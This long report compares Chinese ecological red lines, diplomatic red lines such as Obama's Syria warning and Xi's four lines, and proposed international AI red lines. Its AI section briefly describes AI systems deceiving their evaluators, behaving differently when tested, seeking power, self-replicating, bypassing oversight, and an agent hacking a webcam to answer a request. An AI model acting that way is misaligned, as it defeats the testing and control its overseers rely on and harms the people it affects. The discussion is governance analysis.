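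### Satellites, inspectors and penalties

China monitors the red line with a network of satellites, aircraft and ground stations. In the Qinghai part of the planned Qilian Mountains national park, officials have installed more than 1,700 monitoring devices and laid 520 kilometres of optical cable. They use the system to watch for human activity and have also tracked five snow leopards. In Shandong, software flags suspicious patches of land in images. If an image shows a new road, an inspector still has to find out whether somebody certified it as a limited activity.

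Under the ministry's supervision rules, environment departments check construction and also review whether ecological functions have changed, whether officials have repaired earlier damage and whether restoration projects have worked. Local governments have day-to-day responsibility. Under Nanjing's 2023 rules, the city government is responsible for the whole system, while the bodies responsible for particular areas include district governments and the office that runs a martyrs' cemetery.

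The Code places central and provincial inspectors above these local bodies. After an inspection, the local government must list each problem, who will fix it, the deadline, and who will check the result. Officials who neglected their duties face discipline under state rules. Members of the public can report violations. An environmental group can sue over damage to the public interest if it has registered with a city-level or higher authority and has worked in the field for five years without breaking the law.

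The penalty for a company depends on what it did. A firm that builds an industrial waste facility inside the red line faces a fine, and the police can act against its legal representative and others responsible. For damage to forests, grassland or wetlands, the Code refers to the separate laws on each. It also penalises construction that breaks a local "access list", the officials' list of what people may build in each zone. Someone who builds a hotel in a protected forest might therefore face punishment under forest law, rather than for a general offence of crossing the red line.

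In a thesis written three years before the Code, Li Defeng named unclear legal liability as one of the system's main weaknesses and warned that the red line could fail unless liability was made clear. The Code's specific penalties address part of that criticism, but their effect will depend on local enforcement. Caixin Global described such enforcement in 2018 as a key challenge because local officials also face pressure to raise economic output.

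### Rival ministries, before and after

In late 2013, departments were still issuing rival red lines. Dialogue Earth complained that the term had no clear meaning and doubted that a new wave of red lines would be more than "another rush for projects, funding and land".

The 2017 opinions were meant to end the rivalry. Peng Yingdeng, a member of the environment ministry's expert panel on impact assessment, told Liu that the issuer mattered because the Party and the State Council could bind all the ministries, which no single ministry could do. He said any disagreement would now have to be resolved within one system. Peng expected the policy to be harder to carry out in poorer provinces such as Yunnan, where counties were still trying to get new chemical plants built.

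Later reforms cleared up much of the confusion over definitions. There is now one map, one approval procedure and one national list of permitted activities. Under the Code, the natural resources ministry manages the map and controls how people use land, while the environment ministry supervises protection. The earlier competing red lines did not separate management from supervision.

Li Defeng found in a thesis that the ecological, farmland and urban lines still overlapped on the ground. Li proposes that urban boundaries should give way to the ecological line, and that conflicts with farmland should be resolved differently in different parts of the zone. Li also finds the internal zoning vague, much as critics had found the whole idea a decade earlier. *生态保护红线管控主要问题及对策建议探讨*, a journal article on Hubei province, describes the arrangements for managing the red line after 2022 as still exploratory.

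### What has changed inside the line

The main evidence on results is the government's own assessment, the 2025 *Blue Book on Ecological Protection Red Lines*. Since officials drew the line, forest area inside it has grown by 3,344 square kilometres and water area by 320, according to People's Daily. Average plant cover rose by 1.29%, and net primary productivity, the rate at which plants add new growth, rose by 2.22%. CGTN (2025) adds that mangrove cover increased by 22%, live coral by 5.5% and seagrass beds by 9.4%.

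The gain in forest is about 0.1% of the land inside the line. The policy is meant mainly to prevent losses, so a small gain does not count against it, and the figures on building and mining are a more direct test. Built land in towns and villages shrank by 6.5 square kilometres and mining land by 5.6, so neither use expanded overall.

But CGTN also reports a "regulated increase" in infrastructure such as transport links and water works, without giving a figure. If new roads and reservoirs took more than about 12 square kilometres, they used more land than the ban recovered, and the total area under construction and mining rose. That increase may have been entirely lawful, since the rules make an exception for unavoidable infrastructure.

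The change is larger at sea, where the area in use inside the red line fell by 873 square kilometres from its 2022 level, a drop of more than 35%. People were therefore using at most about 2,500 square kilometres in 2022, or less than 2% of the marine zone. CGTN describes this as a fall in "human activity", but the figure measures only area, and boats can work a smaller area more intensively.

None of these comparisons shows how much of the change the red line caused. Wet years can increase plant growth, and the government was also paying for restoration, which a ban on clearing forest does not achieve by itself. Between 2021 and 2025 it set up 27 large ecological restoration projects and 68 for abandoned mines, some of them inside the line. A stronger test would compare land just inside the line with similar land just outside, before and after 2022.

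Some of the success stories also began too early to be results of the finished national red line map. People's Daily credits strict management with reviving the Tiaodeng River in Chongqing, where ammonia nitrogen at the river's mouth fell by 97%. But local authorities started closing 550 polluting workshops there in 2018, four years before China finished the map, and could have done so under ordinary pollution law.

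Zou and Liu estimated in 2019 that a red line over about 25% of the land would include the habitats of about 95% of rare and endangered species and 45% of the carbon that land plants absorb. If those estimates are right, the planners chose well, because the zone held far more of both than its size alone would suggest. The figures are better evidence about where officials drew the line than about what it achieved. Whether that land stays protected depends on the certificates, exemptions and boundary changes that officials approve from now on.

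## Red lines as warnings between states

No higher authority enforces a diplomatic red line, so it works only if the other state believes the warning. If it works, the government that drew it does not have to carry out its threat. PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn* uses a definition by Bruno Tertrais, a French security scholar, to study Russia's threats over Ukraine. Under that definition, a government makes statements, mostly in public, to influence what an adversary intends to do. The statements refer to a threshold and to what the government will do if the adversary deliberately crosses it.

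### What makes a warning believable

Political scientists call this deterrence. According to Harvey and Mitton's *Fighting for Credibility* (2016), a state must define the unacceptable act clearly, show that it is committed to the interest at stake, have the means to respond, and show that it is willing to use them. The adversary should then expect to lose more than it gains by going ahead.

Suppose an act is worth 10 units to a government, and the threatened punishment would do it 40 units of harm. The government expects to gain by going ahead unless it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in four (10 ÷ 40). If the punishment would do 200 units of harm but the government thinks it has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected harm is just 4 units, so a severe threat with little credibility can deter less than a modest, credible one.

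The economist Stephen Roach gives a different list. Roach, in *China's Red Line Inflation Problem*, asks four questions of any red line:

- **Clarity:** which act crosses it?
- **Attribution:** who determines whether someone has crossed it?
- **Consequences:** what happens then?
- **Authority:** does the leader have the political backing at home to respond?

Attribution and authority are useful additions because a state with the aircraft and the will to respond may still fail to prove who carried out an attack, or lose a vote at home on whether to respond. Roach's list leaves out military means, but this matters less when the United States or China gives the warning.

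A warning works best when the state issuing it has already committed itself to act, according to World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism*, which cites Cold War Berlin and the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas as examples. American troops were stationed in both places, so an attacker could not easily have avoided fighting the United States.

Both of those red lines were demands that the other side leave things as they were. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on the legal limits of such threats, points out that a red line can also compel. A state does this by drawing the line somewhere other than the present or expected state of affairs, so that the adversary has to change course to avoid crossing it. This demands more of the adversary, because it has to give something up and others can see it do so.

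### Obama's warning to Syria

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war was "a red line for us" and would have "enormous consequences". The warning also covered "movement on the chemical weapons front". Obama did not say how large an attack would cross the line or what the consequences would be. He said such an act would change his calculations, which committed him to reconsider his policy but not to bomb Syria.

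On 21 August 2013 the Syrian military attacked rebel areas in Ghouta, east of Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin. Harvey and Mitton put the dead at 1,400, including 400 children, and call the attack a clear failure of deterrence. By their count, the Syrian military had already carried out 11 chemical attacks without an American response, so President Bashar al-Assad had some reason to doubt that the United States would respond to another.

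Obama argued for air strikes, but Britain's House of Commons voted against taking part, and he then asked Congress for authorization. On 3 September a Senate committee backed limited strikes for up to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Secretary of State John Kerry then said, in an unscripted remark at a press conference, that Assad could avoid the strikes by handing over all of Syria's chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's main ally, accepted at once and persuaded him to agree. Syria admitted for the first time that it had the weapons, joined the treaty that bans them and gave inspectors a list of its stocks, and the United States did not strike.

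By Roach's conditions, Obama's warning was clearest about the prohibited act and weakest on consequences and authority. Obama had not said in advance how he would respond, and he sought Congress's backing only after the breach. Roach concludes that the red line became a failed test of American credibility.

Harvey and Mitton read the same events as a success. The threat did not prevent the Ghouta attack, but it made Assad give up weapons that he valued in the war and as a deterrent against Israel. They argue that the request to Congress added to the pressure because the committee's vote made strikes more likely. They also wrote that Syria was continuing to comply, but the 2013 deal did not end its use of chemical weapons. Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, reports that the regime used sarin again in 2017, after which President Donald Trump ordered a strike on the air base involved, and that there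 were growing signs of chlorine attacks from the end of that year. Tertrais still thinks the regime would probably have used far more sarin if Western governments had not mobilized, which is plausible but impossible to check.

The effect on America's reputation is harder to settle. Some analysts, and members of French president François Hollande's team, believed that the retreat encouraged Vladimir Putin to act in Ukraine and emboldened Iran and North Korea. But historical research by Daryl Press, Jonathan Mercer and Ted Hopf found that governments judge a threat by the power and interests at stake at the time, rather than by whether the other side kept its word in the past. Harvey and Mitton reply that these scholars tested a crude theory in which only past behaviour counts, and that adversaries use past behaviour to work out what a state's interests are. Harvey and Mitton still agree that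 fighting solely for a reputation is foolish. Putin moved against Ukraine within months of the retreat, but the timing alone does not show that Syria influenced his decision.

In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) make the narrower criticism that the United States carried out its policy badly, whether or not the policy was wise, and needlessly damaged its relations with France.

France later set a red line of its own and then narrowed it. In May 2017 President Emmanuel Macron promised reprisals for "any use of chemical weapons" in Syria. By March 2018 his office was promising a firm response to proven use that killed civilians. A chlorine attack that injured a hundred people but killed nobody would have crossed the first line but not the second. Chlorine use was also hard to prove, because some of its effects resemble those of ordinary explosions.

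Tertrais also discusses the objection that forbidding one weapon seems to permit all the others, but still considers red lines indispensable. In *Putin Has No Red Lines*, the former diplomat Nigel Gould-Davies calls the term "a bad metaphor" because it implies that a state has defined limits to what it will accept. Macron's changing promise supports that criticism, since the limit moved as enforcement became harder.

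### When Xi drew four red lines

China also uses red lines to warn other states. The four on its best-known list are Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's "path and system", and its right to development. Roach writes that President Xi Jinping put all four to President Joe Biden in Bali in November 2022. Garekar (2026), in *China has laid out its red lines; what are America's?*, traces them to the two presidents' meeting in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Chinese records explain why the dates differ.

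*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi discussed all four subjects but called only Taiwan a red line, "the first red line that must not be crossed". "First" suggests that there were others, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi named one when he briefed reporters after the meeting. According to the ministry's *Wang Yi Briefs the Media on the Meeting* (2022), Wang said Xi had told Biden that any attempt to subvert the Party's leadership or the socialist system would mean "stepping on the bottom line and crossing the red line".

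The full list was public by 12 September 2024, when China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, presented it in a speech, according to Chinascope's *Chinese Ambassador to the U.S. Lays Down Four "Red Lines"*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) quotes Xi on 16 November calling the four subjects "four red lines for China" that "must not be challenged". The next day, according to the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a ministry spokesperson said that Xi had already underscored the four in Bali. The subjects therefore date from 2022, but the Bali record does not contain a list called the "four red lines", and the spokesperson applied that label to the meeting two years later.

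Xie has since repeated the list regularly. In November 2025, he said he hoped the United States would avoid "crossing them and causing trouble", as McCarthy reported in *China warns Taiwan and human rights remain among its ‘red lines’*. He repeated the list in People's Daily the day before Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's US ambassador warns on 'red lines' ahead of Trump, Xi meeting* (2026).

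### What would cross them

"Causing trouble" is a vague consequence, and the forbidden acts are not much clearer. Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China’s “Four Red Lines” and Its Warning to Trump* works out what each line probably covers:

| Red line | What China wants the United States to avoid |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | At the least, diplomatic recognition or support for UN membership; ideally, arms sales and closer security ties as well |
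| Democracy and human rights | Pressure over Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong |
| Path and system | Questioning Party rule, setting the Party against the Chinese people, or seeking regime change |
| Right to development | Tariffs and export controls, especially on advanced chips and the equipment to make them |

When Xi presented the list in Lima, the United States was already selling arms to Taiwan, criticizing China over Xinjiang and restricting chip exports. On these matters, the red lines are attempts to compel a change in policy rather than to deter a new act.

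Taiwan comes closest to meeting Roach's conditions. Wang Yi said in 2022 that China would act under its Anti-Secession Law if any of the three types of serious event it names happened. In Beijing in May 2026, Xi told Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead the two countries into collision or even conflict. China Youth Daily's *中美元首三次会晤 台湾问题红线越划越清晰* (2026) quotes Zheng Zhenqing, a Taiwan specialist at Tsinghua University, as saying that Xi drew a red line (划定红线) at that meeting, set out the rules in Washington in September and pressed for action in Shenzhen in November.

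The newspaper's headline says the line is becoming ever clearer. A week after the Beijing meeting, Washington suspended a planned $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Trump's statement is weak evidence that the warning worked, because Biden had said the same in Bali and Lima, and Xi had asked Trump in September to go further and oppose independence. The suspension is stronger evidence, but Washington can resume the sale, and Wang Yingjin of Renmin University told the newspaper that arms sales might well continue.

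### Red-line inflation

Roach accuses China of "red-line inflation". If Taiwan matters most, it is unclear what the other three lines are for, and whether China would relax about them if it got its way on Taiwan. A long list also leaves less to negotiate, since a compromise on one item looks like surrender. If China lets a breach pass, the United States may ignore its next warning and start a conflict by accident. Roach thinks the United States also has several red lines but defines them more loosely. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, told Garekar that analysts could only try to infer what those lines were.

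Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations argue that the list has purposes besides deterrence, and that Beijing probably knew Washington would not respect the four lines. Publishing them could still let China signal that it would respond sharply to pressure, create a written record it could later use to blame the United States, and show which subjects it cares about most. On this reading, a breach would not show that China had been bluffing, because it never expected full compliance.

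Events since Lima fit that reading better for development than for Taiwan. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls again in December 2024, within weeks of the meeting. If the Council is right about what the fourth line covers, this crossed it, yet Xi and Trump still met three times in 2026. Xi has not described Taiwan as something the two countries could disagree about with so few consequences. China therefore seems to attach different threats to the four lines. This makes the list informative about China's priorities, but it also supports Roach's complaint, because an American official cannot tell from the term alone which breach would be dangerous.

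### A warning and a joint ban

Xi's four red lines restrict only the United States. At the same meeting in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the United States Institute of Peace, China had not said this before. The official accounts do not call this commitment a red line, but it is closer than Xi's four to what scientists mean by an AI red line, because it applies to both countries and neither backed it with a threat.

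Roach's conditions change when states share the limit. A state that issues a warning can decide for itself whether someone has crossed the line, while the parties to a joint ban need evidence that all of them will accept, including evidence about themselves. A warning comes with at least a hint of retaliation, but a joint ban may have no penalty unless the parties agree on one. A leader who joins a ban on dangerous AI needs the authority to restrain their own country's companies and armed forces, rather than the backing to punish another country.

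A warning can support a ban, as it did when Syria joined the existing treaty against chemical weapons to avoid American air strikes. But the United States could threaten Syria at fairly low risk to itself. Neither the United States nor China could threaten the other over an AI system at such low risk, so a ban covering both would have to rely more on inspection and on each side's interest in keeping it.

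A Chinese official therefore knows "red line" both as a limit that Beijing sets for a county and as a warning that Beijing gives to Washington. In both uses, one side draws the line and the other has to respect it. A limit that Chinese and foreign participants agree on fits neither use, and the diplomatic use could make an official suspicious of it. China counts its right to development among its red lines and resents American controls on AI chips, so an official could see a foreign proposal to limit AI capabilities as an attempt to cross one of those lines.

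## AI red lines as bans on uses and behaviours

The red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 would apply to AI systems in every country, including the United States, so a Chinese official might find them easier to accept than a demand from Washington. But governments would still have to agree on what a shared ban forbids.

Surveillance shows how a ban on a use differs from a ban on a behaviour. A ban on use could forbid a city from watching its streets with AI cameras, while still allowing software capable of doing so. A ban on behaviour would apply even if nobody intended any harm. For example, if a user asks an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, to find out who keeps blocking the driveway, and the agent breaks into a neighbour's webcam, it violates the ban even though the request was legitimate. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* gives improper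 surveillance through webcams as its example of such behaviour.

Bans on uses and bans on behaviours need different enforcement. Courts can punish people who misuse AI but cannot punish an AI system, so the World Economic Forum suggests that behavioural bans may also need design requirements that take effect before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, says a system should obey such a ban even when a user orders it not to or tries to trick it. In practice, a ban on behaviour makes developers responsible for what their systems might do when other people use them.

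### The five clauses of the Beijing statement

IDAIS lists five red lines and plans to add others at later meetings. The clauses on replication, cyberattacks and deception set out what no AI system should be *able* to do. The power-seeking clause restricts what a system does, and the weapons clause restricts how much it helps people develop weapons.

The replication clause covers exact copies and also new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". It requires people to help with the replication as well as approve it. But the phrase "able to" leaves the test conditions undefined. A model on a locked-down server might be unable to copy itself, but could do so easily if somebody gave it the password to a cloud computing account. A regulator could test the model with no tools, with the tools its developer provides or with those a thief might provide, and reach a different verdict each time.

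Self-improvement is harder to separate from ordinary work. At a meeting in London in December 2025, experts noted that companies were already using AI systems to train and improve others, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The Beijing clause permits this if people approve the work and help with it. It does not specify whether one engineer's approval of a month-long automated run would be enough, or how much the engineer would have to contribute.

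Under the clause on power seeking, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". "Unduly" implies that some increases are acceptable, but the clause gives no way to tell which. For example, an agent gains a little power when it rents extra computers to finish a user's job. The OECD-hosted article suggests a more testable definition of power seeking, as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. This definition leaves out permission, so an agent could cross the line by buying much faster hardware even if its owner told it to. It also replaces "unduly" with "substantially", which is unclear too.

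Under the weapons clause, no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, so the clause's reach depends on what counts as substantial. A regulator could measure the increase with an "uplift study", which compares people working alone with people who have AI help. In an invented example, 2 novices in 100 can complete a difficult planning task alone and 6 can do it with AI, while the figures for trained scientists are 60 and 66. Either increase could count as substantial, because the AI triples the novices' success rate and raises the scientists' by only a tenth, but produces more additional successes among the scientists (6 per 100, compared with 4).

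The clause mentions designing weapons but not making them. It may still cover help with making a known weapon, because its second half refers to violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which also ban production.

The cyberattack clause bans systems that can "autonomously" carry out attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Whether a loss is serious depends on the victim, since losing $10 million could close a small hospital but barely affect a large bank. It is also unclear whether an attack is autonomous if a person chooses the target and the AI does everything else. The clause makes no exception for security firms that attack a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses, even though a system that did this well would have the banned ability.

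The clause on deception protects the other four. No system should be able to "consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand whether it can or is likely to cross the other lines. If it could, they couldn't rely on their tests. The wording doesn't require intent to deceive, which is useful because intent is hard to establish in software. But "consistently" may excuse a system that misleads its testers only occasionally, and a single deception just before release could get a dangerous system approved.

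### Registration, audits and market access

The scientists also set out how governments could enforce these lines:

1. Governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They can then see the most advanced systems in their territory and stop the spread or operation of dangerous ones.
2. National regulators adopt requirements that match a global standard.
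3. An international audit checks whether each country's rules meet that standard.
4. Access to global markets depends on the result.

Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that a system is safe. A regulator could keep a system off the market without proving that it was dangerous. IDAIS also asks developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

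A registration threshold based on computing power can become outdated as methods improve, a problem that participants in London also raised. If registration begins at 10²⁶ operations and a new method cuts the computing needed for a given ability to a tenth, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations and never register it. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs to be registered.

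The proposed audit examines countries' regulations, so it could miss poor enforcement of good rules. The loss of foreign markets would also put less pressure on a large country than on a small one, because developers in the United States or China could still sell at home. The statement calls for international institutions with "enforcement mechanisms" but does not describe those mechanisms. Unlike the first IDAIS statement, it does not call for the immediate shutdown of a system that crosses a line.

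### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, a much larger group issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the call during the UN General Assembly and manage it.

More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the call at its launch. By mid-2026 it had over 300 individual supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and more than 90 organisations. The signatories include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, lead author on the Chinese paper on existential redlines. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as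 an individual, so his signature does not commit the company.

The campaign does not endorse specific red lines, which probably helped it to attract such a varied group. It offers these examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats:

| Uses of AI | Behaviours of AI systems |
|---|---|
| Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks by agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
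| Using weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation |
| Passing an AI off as a human | Continuing to run after people have lost control |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | |
| Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | |

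The behavioural examples are all bans on developing, deploying or releasing certain systems, so people would bear the legal duty there too. The self-replication example is weaker than the Beijing clause because it requires human authorisation but not human assistance. If an AI system built its successor alone with a manager's approval, it would violate the Beijing clause but not this ban.

The organisers' timetable was more modest than their demand, because even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have begun negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a clearer list. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

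The campaign has held workshops and talked to diplomats from more than 20 countries. It reports that the same six areas of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up "independently" at every workshop. That is modest evidence of agreement, because people who attend a workshop on AI red lines are likely to share many of the organisers' concerns.

Governments have moved closer to the idea but have not adopted it. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). About a week later, AI executives signed a "morally binding" promise to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

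On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop an inclusive framework for managing AI risks by late 2027. Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline of the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

### Article 5, a ban with fines

The European Union already has legal bans of this kind. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5 of the Act originally prohibited eight practices:

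- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- indiscriminate collection of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people into certain categories by their biometric data
- live biometric identification of people at a distance for law enforcement

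Several of these bans have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and Article 5 allows police to use live identification for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, research before a product reaches the market, or purely personal use. The Act therefore bans certain practices and leaves the technology legal. Cameras that read emotions are illegal in a classroom, but in most other places they count as "high-risk" products that must meet safety requirements.

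A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 billion could be fined up to €14 billion.

The bans took effect in February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum dates their enforcement from August 2025, and the European Commission dates it from August 2026, probably because the Act's rules on fines began to apply in 2025 and its rules on market surveillance in 2026. By early 2026, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, so there was no evidence of how the fines would work in practice.

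The European Commission also has to review the list of banned practices every year. Its first review, *On the need to review the list of prohibited AI practices* (2026), set two conditions for a new ban. The practice has to undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way the current list does not cover, and other EU laws have to leave a gap. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, which would have brought Article 5 closer to the Beijing clause on cyberattacks. The Commission thought existing law seemed to cover the danger, and it only marked the subject for monitoring.

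When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most saw no need to change the list of bans in Article 5. By March 2026, the Council, which represents their governments, wanted a ban on AI "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the European Parliament backed a similar ban on intimate images, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The resulting law added two bans to the list, both effective from 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

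The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) divides responsibility between the companies that supply a system and those that use it. A supplier breaks the law if it intends the system to produce the banned material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without major technical changes and the supplier has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A company that uses a system breaks the law only if it uses the system to produce that material. The law makes exceptions for police investigations and for testing whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, and it allows doctors to treat patients who are unable to consent.

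These bans restrict use and behaviour, but not capability. The law still allows suppliers to develop the technical ability to generate images. An image model that could produce a forbidden picture is therefore legal if its safeguards reliably prevent it from doing so. If legislators had used the "able to" wording of the Beijing statement, the ability itself might have been a breach, though they would still have had to decide whether to test the model with or without its safeguards.

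### Three tests of a good red line

The World Economic Forum proposes three tests for a red line on behaviour:

- **Clarity:** people can define and measure the forbidden behaviour.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation does severe harm and clearly conflicts with social norms.
- **Universality:** the ban applies consistently across situations, places and times.

The contributors, who include Stuart Russell, admit that some of their examples fail. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its value depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation and discrimination have different legal meanings in different countries.

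The Beijing clauses also meet these tests unevenly. Few people would defend helping someone design a biological weapon, and an international treaty already bans such weapons, but the clause about them is unclear. Self-replication is easier to define, because a tester can see whether a working copy exists, but it is less obviously unacceptable, since people routinely copy software and the danger comes from what an uncontrolled copy might do. A law can also be useful while falling well short of universality, as Article 5 does by banning emotion recognition only in two settings and only in Europe.

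The tests can also conflict. Governments may agree more easily on a vague ban, since each can interpret it in its own way, while a precise ban exposes their disagreements.

### Objections and replies

Critics have a good case that the Beijing statement is too vague, but its supporters can answer that definitions improve with use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends that regulators first define what is clearly allowed and what is clearly forbidden, then use particular cases to narrow the grey area between them. European law works similarly. The new bans in Article 5 depend on words such as "reasonable" and "adequate", and *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each case needs its own assessment.

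This answers only part of the objection. The EU has regulators to apply the words and a court to settle disputes about them. Nobody has that authority over the Beijing statement, so American and Chinese regulators could read "unduly" differently and both claim to comply.

Verification is harder, because developers do not understand their models well enough to predict everything they will do, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. To be 95% confident that a system breaks a rule less than once in a million attempts, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of request tested, and attackers look for unusual requests that get round safeguards.

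The OECD-hosted article concedes that developers of many current systems based on large language models "probably" could not prove compliance. It argues that society should set the standard by how much risk it can accept, as it does for nuclear power stations, and that developers who cannot meet the standard should redesign their systems. A government that followed this advice strictly might have to keep many of today's leading AI products off the market. The Beijing statement is more flexible, because it accepts "rigorous empirical evaluations" as well as proofs. The plan is therefore either a testing regime or close to a moratorium, depending on how convincing a demonstration of compliance has to be.

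In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) reply instead that regulators can limit how companies develop and release the most advanced AI, and that independent auditors can check whether the companies comply. This is more practical than proving how a model will behave in every situation. But confirming that a company ran the required tests does not show that the tests would catch every danger.

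A separate criticism comes from Zeng and colleagues, who support red lines but call the Beijing list "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains why it contains those five. They divide an AI catastrophe into three stages: something triggers a failure, the system starts to cause harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. Red lines should remove likely triggers, help people react quickly, or slow the spread. On that basis, they propose that AI must not:

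- bypass effective human oversight
- help anyone to target masses of people without their consent
- change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental systems without human authorisation
- independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

The paper's theory reveals a gap in the Beijing list, which contains nothing like the paper's ban on mass surveillance and manipulation. The paper tries to fit all five Beijing clauses into its own four, but they fit imperfectly. It places help with weapons under independent research by AI, although the Beijing clause is about AI that helps people. The paper's list is also vague, and it acknowledges that terms such as "critical decisions" still need definitions.

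In its defence, the Beijing list was openly incomplete, and Zeng and colleagues themselves call it an initial step. Scientists who disagree about theory can still agree that certain acts are too dangerous. Zeng's later support for the Global Call is consistent with the criticism, because the call does not commit its supporters to any particular list.

Some experts doubt that rival governments would respect any red line. Participants in London expected governments and companies to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough. They also thought a universal ban on dangerous self-improvement would need cooperation between the United States and China.

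The evidence on US-China cooperation on AI in 2026 is mixed. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) placed AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting because of concerns about catastrophic risk. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving further apart.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that rival states have agreed on bans before. Governments signed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But that figure covers only what states declared, and Syria used sarin again after declaring its stocks. A hidden AI model would be harder for inspectors to detect than a chemical weapons stockpile, because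 someone can copy a model without anything going missing from where the original is stored.

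## Red lines in Chinese AI policy and laboratory frameworks

Chinese officials have called for red lines on AI since at least January 2024, when Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI development needed a red line that nobody should cross. Li said people had to control machines and not the other way round, but he did not say which systems or acts would cross it. Officials and government advisers have since applied the term to jobs, data and the law as well as to loss of control, so two speakers who both call for "red lines" may want to limit different things.

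### What officials and advisers want to limit

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, said China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines", China Daily reported. "High lines" is odd English. It could be a translation of 高压线, the high-voltage line, in which case Li was promising penalties, or of 高线, a standard to aspire to, which Party writers contrast with the bottom line.

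Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, called at the same session for stronger enforcement against illegal and abusive uses of AI. Yang cited gaps in data security, biased algorithms and deepfakes as examples of new risks. Li also wanted AI to stay "controllable", which could mean controlling a chatbot's answers or preventing a system from escaping its operators.

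Earlier that year, in March 2025, Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of the State Council, raised the issue of jobs at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference on the island of Hainan. Jiang was worried about AI that "simply" replaces workers without improving a service or helping the environment. According to Ji's South China Morning Post report, *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’*, Jiang said that such uses needed "careful scrutiny" and that the government must step in when technology causes extreme harm to people.

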